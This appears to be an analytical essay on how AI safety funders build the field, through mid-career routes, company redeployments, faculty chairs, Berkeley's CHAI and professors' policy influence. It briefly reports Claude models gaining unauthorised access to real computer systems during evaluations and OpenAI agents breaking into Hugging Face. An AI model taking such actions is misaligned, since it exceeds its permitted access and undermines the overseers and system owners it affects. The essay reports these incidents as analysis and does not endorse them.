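### Separate routes for people in mid-career

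*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the field should seek out experienced people instead of waiting for them to apply. Their past work shows what they can do, and many have spent years in the kinds of management and communications jobs that safety organisations struggle to fill. Fellowships suit them badly because someone with a family and a good salary would have to leave a secure job for three months of much lower pay, with no promise of work afterwards. The proposal is to invite people with outstanding records to a weekend workshop, give grants to those who want to change career, and then match them with employers or co-founders. One group has tried the workshop stage with champion debaters picked from competition results.

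Successif, a nonprofit that advises mid-career and senior professionals, argues that if there is little time left, the field needs people who already have skills. This argument is strongest for jobs that use those skills directly. An experienced lawyer who retrains as an alignment researcher, for example, loses much of the advantage of experience.

The proposal's weakest claim is that about a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach someone enough about AI safety. A commenter doubted this, except perhaps for operations staff, and thought most people need help to learn an unfamiliar way of seeing the world. The same commenter liked that the present route is hard, because it selects for commitment, but conceded that it also shuts out committed people with families. A pay cut is a poor test of commitment because whether someone accepts one depends on savings and family circumstances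 as well as motivation. An employer could learn more from a paid trial.

According to 80,000 Hours, employers want evidence that a candidate can make good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few ways to provide it. So employers turn to referrals and people they have met at conferences, which busy professionals have less time to attend.

Successif reported similar difficulties after more than 400 sessions with over 200 people. Its clients worried about money, moving house and disrupting their families, and many experts suddenly felt like impostors. Some kept taking courses because studying felt safer than applying for jobs. Successif found that personal contacts helped far more than applications. One client talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role, so the search may take some people longer than settling into the job.

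These observations can help in designing a programme, but they don't show how many clients changed career because of the advice. When Successif described its earlier work with 102 clients, a commenter with experience of management coaching warned that people can feel much improved without doing their jobs any better.

Arkose, a nonprofit that closed in 2025, reported that it emailed 200 to 500 machine-learning professionals a week, of whom 2.3% responded, and held calls with 311 people in a year and a half. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and almost everyone had only one. Of the 52% of participants who gave feedback straight afterwards, 78% said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. If the call did nothing for the people who gave no feedback, the share falls to 41% of all participants.

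Arkose's calls were cheap. In its final appeal, Arkose asked for at least $200,000, which with its remaining money would pay for a year of operation and 300 to 800 calls, or at least $250 to $670 a call. Arkose considered bringing a senior researcher's involvement forward by one to three months a great outcome. If the median time until transformative AI is four years, about 70 people would each have to start a month sooner to equal one additional researcher.

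If 41% of calls really saved a month, Arkose was paying roughly $40,000 to $115,000 for the equivalent of an additional researcher, which is less than even the favourable estimate for MATS. If only 5% did, it was paying $350,000 to $930,000. Feedback given minutes after a call can't show which estimate is closer, because nobody has had time to change jobs. Arkose also surveyed people six months later but kept individual successes private to protect participants.

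Arkose closed because it couldn't raise enough money. Several funders had told it that it came close to their standard, but it got very little feedback on why it fell short. Its staff guessed that funders feared clumsy outreach might put senior researchers off AI safety. High Impact Professionals, another programme for mid-career people, survived with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff in 2025 and received a grant from Coefficient Giving that funded it for two more years. It later removed a few career changes from its results because they had never happened, which it could find out only by following people into their jobs.

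### When a company redeploys its own engineers

AI companies can reassign experienced people much faster than a charity can recruit them. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that threats to the company were growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Every team had to meet strict criteria before its members returned to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

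The company now allows fewer accounts standing access to model weights and customer data, and it blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nobody needed years of training to make these changes, since the engineers already knew the systems and a security team had decided what they should achieve. An outsider would have been slower, and the example is little evidence of how quickly an engineer could learn to do alignment research.

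Anthropic also admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such evaluations. Another 150 engineers working through the same list would not have prevented this, because someone first had to notice what was missing from it.

The redeployment suggests that charities needn't train many engineers for this kind of work inside AI companies, and the MATS interviews support that view. Putting a safety method into a commercial model means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Interviewees said that people can't learn to do this outside the leading companies, which mostly fill such jobs with engineers they already employ. Nonprofits and universities have no similar reserve of staff, so a charity's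 money probably makes more difference there.

### What an experienced hire costs and adds

Good engineers are expensive. To use invented figures, suppose one costs a nonprofit $300,000 a year, including overheads, while a former fellow costs $150,000. The $218,000 that Open Philanthropy spent on its average PhD fellow would pay for the engineer for less than nine months.

That comparison is unfair to the engineer, because a salary pays for work, while a fellowship pays mostly for training and its graduates then need salaries too. Over three years of employment, the engineer costs $900,000. The former fellow costs $450,000 plus about $86,000 for a place at MATS and the average extension. So the engineer has to be about 1.7 times as valuable to justify the higher cost. That seems likely for someone who builds software a whole team depends on or who can supervise others, but unlikely for someone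 who would run the same experiments as the former fellow.

How much a hire adds to AI safety depends as much on the engineer's last job as on the salary. If a nonprofit hires a senior researcher from another safety team, the field gains only what that person achieves beyond what they would have done in the old job, and the old team has to find a replacement. The shortage of supervisors makes such hires more likely, because employers who insist on a recommendation from someone they trust will tend to pick people already in the field. More money for salaries could then mostly raise pay rather than bring in new people.

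Recruits from outside AI safety add more to the field than those hired from other safety teams, even if they start more slowly. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached through direct emails had known nothing about AI safety before the call, so few of them would have joined a safety team soon anyway. A funder considering a grant for senior hires could ask the organisation where the last ten it hired came from. If most came from other safety teams, the funder could offer to pay for the months an outsider needs to learn the field and for their supervisor's time.

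## Funding faculty positions

Safety organisations that are short of supervisors can recruit them from outside the field. A charity can also pay a university to create a faculty post for a supervisor. A professor may take on new students every year for decades, and other funders often pay for most of those students. The drawback is that the money achieves little until the university has hired someone and that person has students.

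### From the gift to the first graduates

The charity and the university first agree on the subject of the post and who pays for what. The university then advertises, interviews candidates and makes an offer, which can easily take a year. Georgetown University announced a $13.7 million gift for a chair in AI in September, apparently of 2025, and planned to launch the post in autumn 2026, according to its student newspaper, The Hoya. When Tufts University announced a gift in February 2026 to help it hire five professors, it was still looking for a director to lead the effort, according to Tufts Now's *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery* (2026).

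The new professor may not start immediately either. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then finishing his PhD at Berkeley, had accepted a job at MIT by July 2020 but wasn't due to start until July 2021 (CHAI, 2020). A professor who arrives in the summer may also have missed that year's doctoral admissions, and so have to wait another year for students.

The table shows the chance of reaching each stage before transformative AI arrives, assuming the same chance of arrival every year. The last row allows a graduate seven years to find a faculty job, recruit a student and see that student finish.

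| Stage | Years after the agreement | Median 4 years away | Median 12 years away | Median 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctoral students join | 2 | 71% | 89% | 94% |
| Those students have a first paper | 4 | 50% | 79% | 89% |
| First students graduate | 7 | 30% | 67% | 82% |
| A graduate's own first student graduates | 14 | 9% | 45% | 67% |

Suppose two students a year join from year 2, and each graduates after five years. The first pair finishes in year 7, and nine pairs have finished by the end of year 15, which makes 18 graduates. To find how many we can expect to finish before the deadline, we multiply each pair by the value of the survival curve in the year they graduate:

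2 × [S(7) + S(8) + … + S(15)]

The number of graduates is about 3.0 if the median date for transformative AI is four years away, 9.6 if it is 12 years away and 13.1 if it is 24 years away. If the faculty search takes a year longer and delays every later step by a year, those numbers fall by 16%, 6% and 3%, respectively.

The students' own research counts too. Over the 15 years, they spend a combined 110 years in the laboratory. If they produce half as much as a trained researcher, as in the earlier examples, that equals 55 years of a trained researcher's work.

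| By the end of year 15 | No deadline | Median 4 years away | Median 12 years away | Median 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 18 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Years of work by students, at half output | 55 | 13 | 33 | 42 |
| Years of work by graduates | 72 | 9 | 36 | 51 |
| Safety graduates, if half choose other topics and the professor may leave | 5.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

With a median forecast of four years until transformative AI, a professor's students do more work before graduating than after. A funder who expects AI that soon should therefore judge a faculty position mainly as a small research group, and ask what the professor and the first few students will work on.

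The last row excludes students who work on something other than safety, assumed to be half, and students who haven't graduated when their professor leaves. The professor is assumed to arrive after one year and then have a 5% chance each year of leaving for industry or another job. Both rates are invented, and excluding a departing professor's remaining students is a bit harsh, since a professor who moves can often keep supervising.

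The case for funding a professor depends heavily on money from other funders. If $1 million in start-up funds creates a post that wouldn't otherwise exist, and others pay for the students, the charity spends about $1.1 million, $340,000 or $250,000 per safety graduate who finishes in time, from the earliest median to the latest. Fellowships at the Open Phil AI Fellowship's average of $218,000 per student would cost about $1.0 million, $580,000 or $500,000 per such graduate, again assuming that half the students choose other topics. Funding the professor therefore looks considerably cheaper at the two later medians. But if the other funders would have supported equally good safety students elsewhere, most of that advantage disappears.

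### Who pays, and who chooses the professor

An endowed chair is a post supported by a permanent fund. The university invests the gift and spends a small part of the fund each year, often around 4%. The size of the fund varies enormously:

- The University of Arizona Foundation describes an anonymous $3.5 million gift that put $2 million into a chair in computer science and engineering and set aside $1.5 million for recruiting engineering professors.
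- A chair at the University of Virginia, held by a scholar of AI ethics and philosophy, cost $10 million, according to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA*.
- Google gave $10 million for a chair at the University of Toronto and the university matched it, as The New Indian's *Hinton Chair of AI* reports.

At 4%, Arizona's $2 million provides $80,000 a year, which is less than the median salary of an assistant professor of computer science. Toronto's $20 million provides $800,000 a year, enough for a professor and several students. A donor who pays for a small chair therefore relies on the university to pay for the rest of the post.

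Permanence is part of the appeal of an endowed chair, and University of Oxford (2024) presents its new AI chair as part of a centuries-old tradition of permanent professorships. But a funder who expects transformative AI soon is paying for many years of work that may come too late. If the fund pays out 4% of the original gift every year and the funder's median estimate for transformative AI is four years away, the university can expect to spend about 23% of the gift before it arrives. If the university spent the gift evenly over five years instead, the expected share would be 67%. With a 12-year median, the shares are 69% and 87%.

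A start-up package avoids this problem because the professor spends it in the laboratory's first years. A research grant also lasts for a fixed period, but it pays for a particular project or group of students and usually goes to someone the university already employs.

Donors to a chair can usually specify its subject, but they have much less control over who gets it. At the University of Virginia, the provost and president choose the holders of the most senior chairs, with the governing board's approval. A new chair also may not add a supervisor. After a $10 million gift, the University of Washington named Noah Smith, who already held a professorship there, the first holder of a new AI chair (University of Washington, 2025). He also became vice provost for AI, which probably leaves him less time for students. The university could use the money it saves on his old post to hire someone else,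 but a donor who wants that should get a written commitment.

A charity has more control over whom it funds if it waits until a university has hired a safety researcher, because it can read that person's papers and then fund the researcher directly. But the post already exists by then, so the money adds students, time or computing, but no new supervisor. Start-up money offered earlier might persuade a department to choose a safety researcher over another candidate. The charity should ask the head of department whom the department would hire without the money, and treat the answer with some caution.

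### What Berkeley's safety centre produced

The best-documented case is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it under Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. Seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan were to take part. All of them already had jobs, so CHAI skipped the slowest early steps.

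The centre probably wouldn't have been created without the grant. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, but most of it was already committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a centre without substantial new money. It knew of no other funder likely to provide that money soon. This evidence came largely from the person asking for the grant, but few grants in the field have stronger evidence that the outcome depended on them.

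Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. In January 2021 it renewed the main grant with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. These two grants and the original one total about $17.7 million over roughly a decade.

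The first version of "The Off-Switch Game", a paper about whether a robot would let a person turn it off, appeared three months after the center's launch, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers had surely been thinking about the problem before the grant, so it isn't clear how much the grant sped up their work.

New doctoral students took much longer. CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 former doctoral students, but gives only five of them a start date after 2016:

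| Student | Years at CHAI | Job listed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder of FAR.AI |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Research scientist at Meta |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director of the Center for AI Safety |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI's model safety team |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Technical staff at OpenAI |

The first of these five finished about six years after the grant, close to the seven years in the worked example, even though CHAI didn't have to hire its professors first. Two of the five lead safety organisations, an impressive result, but both also won Open Phil AI Fellowships, so they might have done well in many departments.

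About eight of the 15 now have jobs that are clearly in AI safety. This rough count excludes people such as Jaime Fisac, a Princeton professor who works on making robots safe around people. Others not counted include a researcher at Cruise, a self-driving car company. So the assumption that half the students choose other topics fits this centre fairly well. However, the list omits Andrea Bajcsy, a recent graduate who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023).

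CHAI had a faster effect on people who were already partly trained. Rohin Shah started a PhD on generating computer programs automatically and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He finished in 2020 and went to DeepMind, where he works on AGI safety. Karthika Mohan spent four years at CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher before becoming a professor at Oregon State (CHAI 2021). Erdem Biyik stayed for about a year before becoming a professor at the University of Southern California.

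Hadfield-Menell's career shows how long it takes before graduates train others. His student Stephen Casper was in the final year of a PhD at MIT by December 2025, more than nine years after the CHAI grant. The worked example would put this stage at 14 years, but Hadfield-Menell had started his own PhD three years before the centre opened. While still a student, Casper was already leading a MATS stream and mentoring for two other programmes.

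A centre can be an expensive way to get more doctoral students. In the year to April 2023, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers and four students completed PhDs, but only two new graduate students joined, the number the worked example assumes for a single professor. The 2021 grant could have supported about 55 doctoral students at the Open Phil AI Fellowship's average cost. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CHAI also employs postdoctoral researchers and staff and does policy work, but a funder who mainly wants more graduates could probably get them for less.

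When Open Philanthropy made the first grant, it recorded a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among its technical advisers. Recording a forecast was a good idea, but predicting how many new students would join, and how many would later work on safety, would have been more useful for deciding whether to fund another centre.

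### Grants to individual professors

Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants to existing professors. In December 2019 it recommended $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley to fund students researching topics such as robustness and teaching AI human values, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. If each student were funded on the terms of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, with $30,000 a year for tuition, the grant would support four or five students at a time.

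David Krueger became an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge in 2021. The grant record *David Krueger* lists $200,000 that February for computing at his new laboratory, which had fewer than two graphics processors (the chips used to train AI) per member. The funder hoped the laboratory would provide a "steady pipeline" of safety researchers. Two months later, Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 over four years to support his research.

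The laboratory started quickly. Lauro Langosco was already one of Krueger's doctoral students when he won an Open Phil AI Fellowship in 2022, and a paper they co-wrote on AI systems that learn the wrong goal appeared at a leading conference that year. Krueger also trained people outside the PhD programme, including Thomas Bush, who was a research assistant in the laboratory and a MATS fellow before starting a doctorate at Oxford.

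Krueger served as a research director at the UK's AI Security Institute and left Cambridge for the University of Montreal in 2024, before the four-year grant had run out. In 2025 he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post funded through Canada's national AI strategy, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. He also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence and has sought donations through Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* still lists him as a professor, but he is on leave for 2026 and isn't accepting new students.

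After five years, this outcome is disappointing for a funder who wanted a steady supply of graduates, though it might please someone who values Krueger's government work and campaigning. The supply depended on one person, who had good reasons to do other things as AI advanced. Professors who expect transformative AI soon may be the most likely to leave, since they share their funders' doubts about work that takes seven years to produce results.

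The two grants cost $450,000 in total. A donor could make 22 similar pairs of grants for the price of a $10 million chair, if it could find 22 suitable professors.

### Faster ways to get more from universities

Existing professors can start sooner than new ones because their universities don't have to create a post first. In April 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $16,604,737 for alignment projects that use deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists David Bau at Northeastern, Ruth Fong at Princeton and Roger Grosse at Toronto among the recipients.

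The time saved depends on whom the professor spends the money on. If a grant pays for new doctoral students, they might join in year 1 instead of year 2 and graduate in year 6 instead of year 7. If the median time to transformative AI is four years, that raises their chance of finishing before it arrives from 30% to only 35%. If the grant instead persuades a current student with two years left to switch to safety in year 1, that student's chance of finishing in time is 59%. A postdoctoral researcher can also start within the year and may soon be ready to supervise others.

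A professor may describe existing work as safety research to win a grant. To guard against this, a funder can compare the proposal with the laboratory's last few papers and keep the first grant short. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Texas at Austin $885,000 over two years for safety research and field-building, as described in Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*.

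Funders can also support interns at a centre they have already funded. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for interns at CHAI, through a nonprofit that works with the centre. Good Ventures says the money was for stipends, software and computing. Such internships are much like short fellowships and can produce supervised research within months.

If a professor has good applicants but no time to supervise them, paying for teaching relief may help more than another research grant. A fifth of the median assistant professor's salary at a private university is about $29,000. If a university accepted that sum to free a fifth of a professor's time, the professor would gain about eight hours a week, enough to supervise several more students. Some universities will charge more or refuse. The funder also needs the professor to agree to spend the time on students rather than on writing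 more papers.

Group-leader posts at research institutes offer some of the benefits of a new professorship with less delay. The leader runs an independent group, usually teaches little, and can hire postdoctoral researchers and engineers at any time of year. The $1 million grant to a group leader at the ELLIS Institute in Germany is similar in size to the start-up money in the worked example. However, an institute often needs a partner university to award doctorates, and the group may close when its funding ends. That second risk matters less to a funder who expects transformative AI within a decade.

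The need for a new professor depends on how busy the existing ones are. A funder could ask every professor who works on safety how many good applicants they turned down last year for lack of money, and how many for lack of time. If money was the main reason, grants to those professors will produce more researchers sooner. If they are short of time even after teaching relief, the field needs more supervisors, and a funder whose median forecast for transformative AI is early should try funding group leaders before endowing a chair.

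## Academic standing and public influence as returns on faculty

Besides training doctoral students, professors advise governments, review papers, teach students outside their laboratories, and sometimes persuade colleagues to take an odd-sounding worry seriously. If this work is valuable enough, funding a faculty post could be a good investment even if few of the professor's doctoral students graduate before transformative AI arrives.

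The table gives rough guesses for a newly created post, with time counted from the day the funder and the university agree on it. An established professor could start on any of these within months. The last two columns assume that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year.

| Return | A new professor might provide it by | What would show that it had happened | In time if the median is 4 years away | In time if the median is 12 years away |
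|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a safety course | Year 3 | More of the department's students go into safety than before the course existed | 59% | 84% |
| Advising governments | Year 5 | An official can name a decision that the advice changed | 42% | 75% |
| Influencing what conferences accept | Year 8 | Safety papers get in more often than equally good ones used to | 25% | 63% |
| Making the concern respectable | Year 10 | Professors without safety grants publish on it or hire for it | 18% | 56% |

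### Three cases from 2026

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, participating governments commissioned a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the second report's reviewers, but its writers had full discretion over the content. None of the 33 people who wrote it under Bengio listed an AI developer as their employer.

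An eminent chair can therefore deliver advice to dozens of governments in little more than a year. It is harder to tell whether they act on it, because the report makes no policy recommendations whose adoption could be traced. Leaving them out probably helps governments with different policies to accept the report. British and Indian ministers praise it in their forewords, but that doesn't show it changed any decisions.

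Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, privately briefed members of Congress on 16 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had also invited Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*).

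The briefing is good evidence of access but weak evidence of influence. Autonomous cyberattacks had already drawn Congress's attention, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Before Hinton arrived, the news outlet Semafor had reported growing support for a bipartisan Senate bill. After the briefing, NDTV Profit still described AI regulation in the Senate as stalled.

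Cotra's invitation also shows that an adviser doesn't need a professorship. She is an independent researcher who helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and co-wrote a report on it only a month before the briefing. A funder could pay for another investigation like this much sooner than it could create a faculty post.

Twenty-two academics, company scientists and policy researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They ask whether, if AI took over AI research, a growing workforce of AI researchers would speed up progress faster than new discoveries became harder to make. They express this balance as a number, r. Once AI research is fully automated, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates they cite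 for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they warn that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power could still prevent an intelligence explosion.

The paper proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated, and placing outside auditors inside some of them. A funder can check the paper's influence by seeing whether later laws include the indicators it lists. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, so a funder shouldn't credit the paper with that agreement.

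### Independence and public trust

Some professors have ties to AI companies, although in theory a professor can tell a government to restrict those companies without worrying about an employer's profits. Of the 22 people who signed the September paper, 13 list a university and four list a company. Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Dawn Song lists only Berkeley, but a South Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, describes her as a vice-president for AI research at Meta. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and Google paid for half of the Toronto chair that bears his name.

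A university affiliation is therefore only a rough sign of independence. A funder paying for impartial advice should ask the professor to disclose income from companies, and may need to supply the computing power that a company would otherwise provide.

Company scientists can also be persuasive because of where they work. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic both signed the call for government oversight in a personal capacity. A politician may find that harder to dismiss than a warning from a professor who has never worked on a frontier model.

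Surveys suggest that the US public prefers scientists to companies. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025) and asked whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers were among the most trusted, though one person in five trusted nobody. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The 15% who knew least about AI's current abilities put the companies first.

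The institute campaigns on AI, and respondents read a description of the controversy over advanced AI before answering many of the questions. But other pollsters also found distrust of companies. In February 2026, 59% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web. Gallup (2026) found people less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

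People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust professors, or the governments they advise. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents doubted that the US government could regulate AI effectively. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 US adults, found slightly more support for industry funding of AI research (52%) than for federal funding (47%). It also found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A professor who becomes identified with one party could lose some of the trust that made their advice valuable.

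### Persuading eminent scientists or creating junior posts

Hinton and Bengio were famous long before they turned to safety, and their fame is much of the reason governments listen to them. No junior post created in AI safety has produced someone of their stature. If a funder wants more scientists with this kind of influence soon, these cases support persuading already eminent scientists to turn to safety.

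The three cases also overlap enough that they are closer to one success than to three. Hinton took part in all of them, and eight of the 22 people who signed the September paper had contributed to the February report in some way. The cases don't show what changed Hinton's or Bengio's mind, so a funder can't tell whether money would change anyone else's.

Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is a better precedent for deliberate persuasion. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), a study for Open Philanthropy, describes how Henry Manne raised money for multi-week seminars that taught economics to law professors. Manne also ran a programme for federal judges, and 40% of them had attended by 1990. Judges could use the lessons in their next case, although attendance alone doesn't show that any of them ruled differently.

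A funder could try something similar with established machine-learning professors. It could invite 40, randomly assign 20 to a session this year and the rest to one next year, and count how many in each group had started a safety project before the second session. This would cost far less than funding a chair and give a result within a year.

Defenders of junior posts can reply that famous people need somebody to supply the evidence. The February report partly supports this. One of its writers was Stephen Casper, whose supervisor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had trained at CHAI. Funders of faculty hope the researchers they support will go on to train others in this way, though the process was slow. In the September paper, asterisks mark Alan Chan, at the nonprofit GovAI, and Sören Mindermann, at Cambridge. Asterisks often indicate who led the work, so the best-known signatories may have done more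 to draw attention to the paper than to write it.

But much of the technical work comes from outside universities. Only 14 of the 33 people who wrote the report under Bengio listed a university affiliation, compared with 17 of its 24 senior advisers. Chan and colleagues took most of their figures on how far AI has automated AI research from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. A funder who mainly wants evidence for the next assessment could get it from a nonprofit without waiting for a university department to hire.

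The other part of the reply is that junior professors will eventually become senior figures. This is probably true, but if it takes 15 years from the funding agreement, the chance of it happening before transformative AI is 7% under a forecast with a median of four years and 42% under one with a median of 12. Someone with the later forecast has a decent reason to fund both junior and senior professors, especially as eminent scientists disagree. Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part in the September paper. Lawmakers who hear a famous scientist on each side will need evidence to choose between them.

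### Reviewing and teaching

Influence through reviewing has the least evidence. A new professor can review papers immediately, but is usually one of several reviewers on a small number of papers. The senior people who choose reviewers, settle disagreements and decide which topics a conference invites have more influence. A funder could test whether these senior people had made a difference by having one panel score old and new submissions, with names and dates removed, and checking whether safety papers now need lower scores to get in. Even if they do, accepting weaker safety papers doesn't necessarily help the field.

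Reviewing is also changing. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. If such papers become common, reviewers who can spot plausible but worthless results will be more valuable, though they will also have far more to read.

Teaching has a more encouraging history. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser thinks funders probably played a major part in this change by spending $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, much of it on new bioethics centres. One of them, the Kennedy Institute, opened in 1971, and some of its early staff wrote the textbook used in the new courses. They also wrote the Belmont Report of 1978,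 an influential statement on the ethics of research with human subjects.

Bioethics went from a new institute to national influence in only seven years, but bioethicists had an unusual opening. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics just as scandals and new treatments made it urgent, so when the government wanted experts, few doctors could compete with bioethicists. AI companies haven't left a similar gap, because they employ safety researchers and write their own safety rules. Academics therefore have to compete with people who know the systems better.

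A textbook can reach many more students than its author teaches, but a funder should still ask how many of those students did anything differently afterwards.

### How a field can lose its standing

Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that barely grew. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both went to the general public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in the nearest established fields.

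Those scientists pushed back. By one account, cryobiologists called cryonics advocates frauds until the advocates threatened to sue, and changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonics advocates out. When the US government wrote its National Nanotechnology Initiative into law in 2003, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is ordinary chemistry and materials science.

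Neither field had working technology, and Muehlhauser accepts that this may be the whole explanation. He calls his conclusions rough impressions, and the account of the cryobiologists comes from a cryonics advocate. Still, AI safety also began with alarming claims about machines that didn't yet exist, and it recruits from the machine-learning departments whose work it criticises. Junior professors can improve the field's standing in a way that a famous convert can't, because colleagues see them do sound technical work every day. A hostile or careless junior professor could damage that standing.

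Some standing can return. When Chan and colleagues list technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward, they include atom-by-atom manufacturing and cite Drexler.

### The pull towards publishable work

Professors earn respect partly by publishing the kind of work their colleagues already value, which can lead them away from the problems a funder cares about. This is a particular risk for junior professors, who need a strong publication record to get tenure. Spending two months drafting a government assessment may do little to help them get it, and working on a safety problem for four years before getting a first result may hurt their chances.

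The two goals don't always conflict. Early law and economics had so many untouched questions that useful papers were also easy to publish. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled getting an article accepted by a major law review four days after having the idea. Parts of AI safety may still be like this.

Some of the questions that matter most to governments are hard to study from a university. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending between people and computing, and how much computing their experiments need, but they note that much of this information exists only inside the companies. A professor without access to it will tend to study questions that smaller, open models can answer, and may publish several good papers without informing the decision a government has to make.

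A funder can reduce this pull by choosing professors who already have tenure, or by getting a department to agree in writing that public reports will count towards tenure. Public work also takes time away from students, as David Krueger's career shows. A funder paying for a professor's public influence should say so in the grant and plan for the professor to train fewer students.

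## What AI safety funders chose to pay for

From 2018 to 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded about $9 million in PhD fellowships, and over roughly a decade it gave Berkeley's safety centre about twice as much. In 2026, under its new name, it gave $160 million to one new research organisation. That grant would have supported more than 700 doctoral students at the PhD fellowship's average cost.

More money, too few staff and a surge of applicants explain some of Coefficient Giving's changes at least as well as the idea that it gave up on long training because it came to expect transformative AI soon. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a strategy post by its president, Emily Oehlsen, gives early arrival as a reason for spending more and deciding faster. But the last PhD class was in 2022, three years before Coefficient Giving set up a team to plan for early arrival.

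### Where Coefficient Giving's money went

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, and Oehlsen expected the 2026 total to pass $1 billion. It's hard to say how much of this paid for training because the grant database sorts grants by broad subject, but a few individual grants show the direction of the spending.

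| Date | What the money paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Five classes of PhD fellows | About $9 million |
| January 2022 | One cohort of the Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.9 million |
| July 2024 | ARENA, a training programme for engineers | $0.3 million |
| January 2025 | ARENA again | $1.0 million |
| 2026 | Redwood Research, over two years | More than $70 million |
| 2026 | Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research | $160 million |

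The last two grants pay mostly for research, so they aren't a direct replacement for PhD stipends. But larger organisations can hire and supervise more people, and many fellowship graduates need jobs and supervision next.

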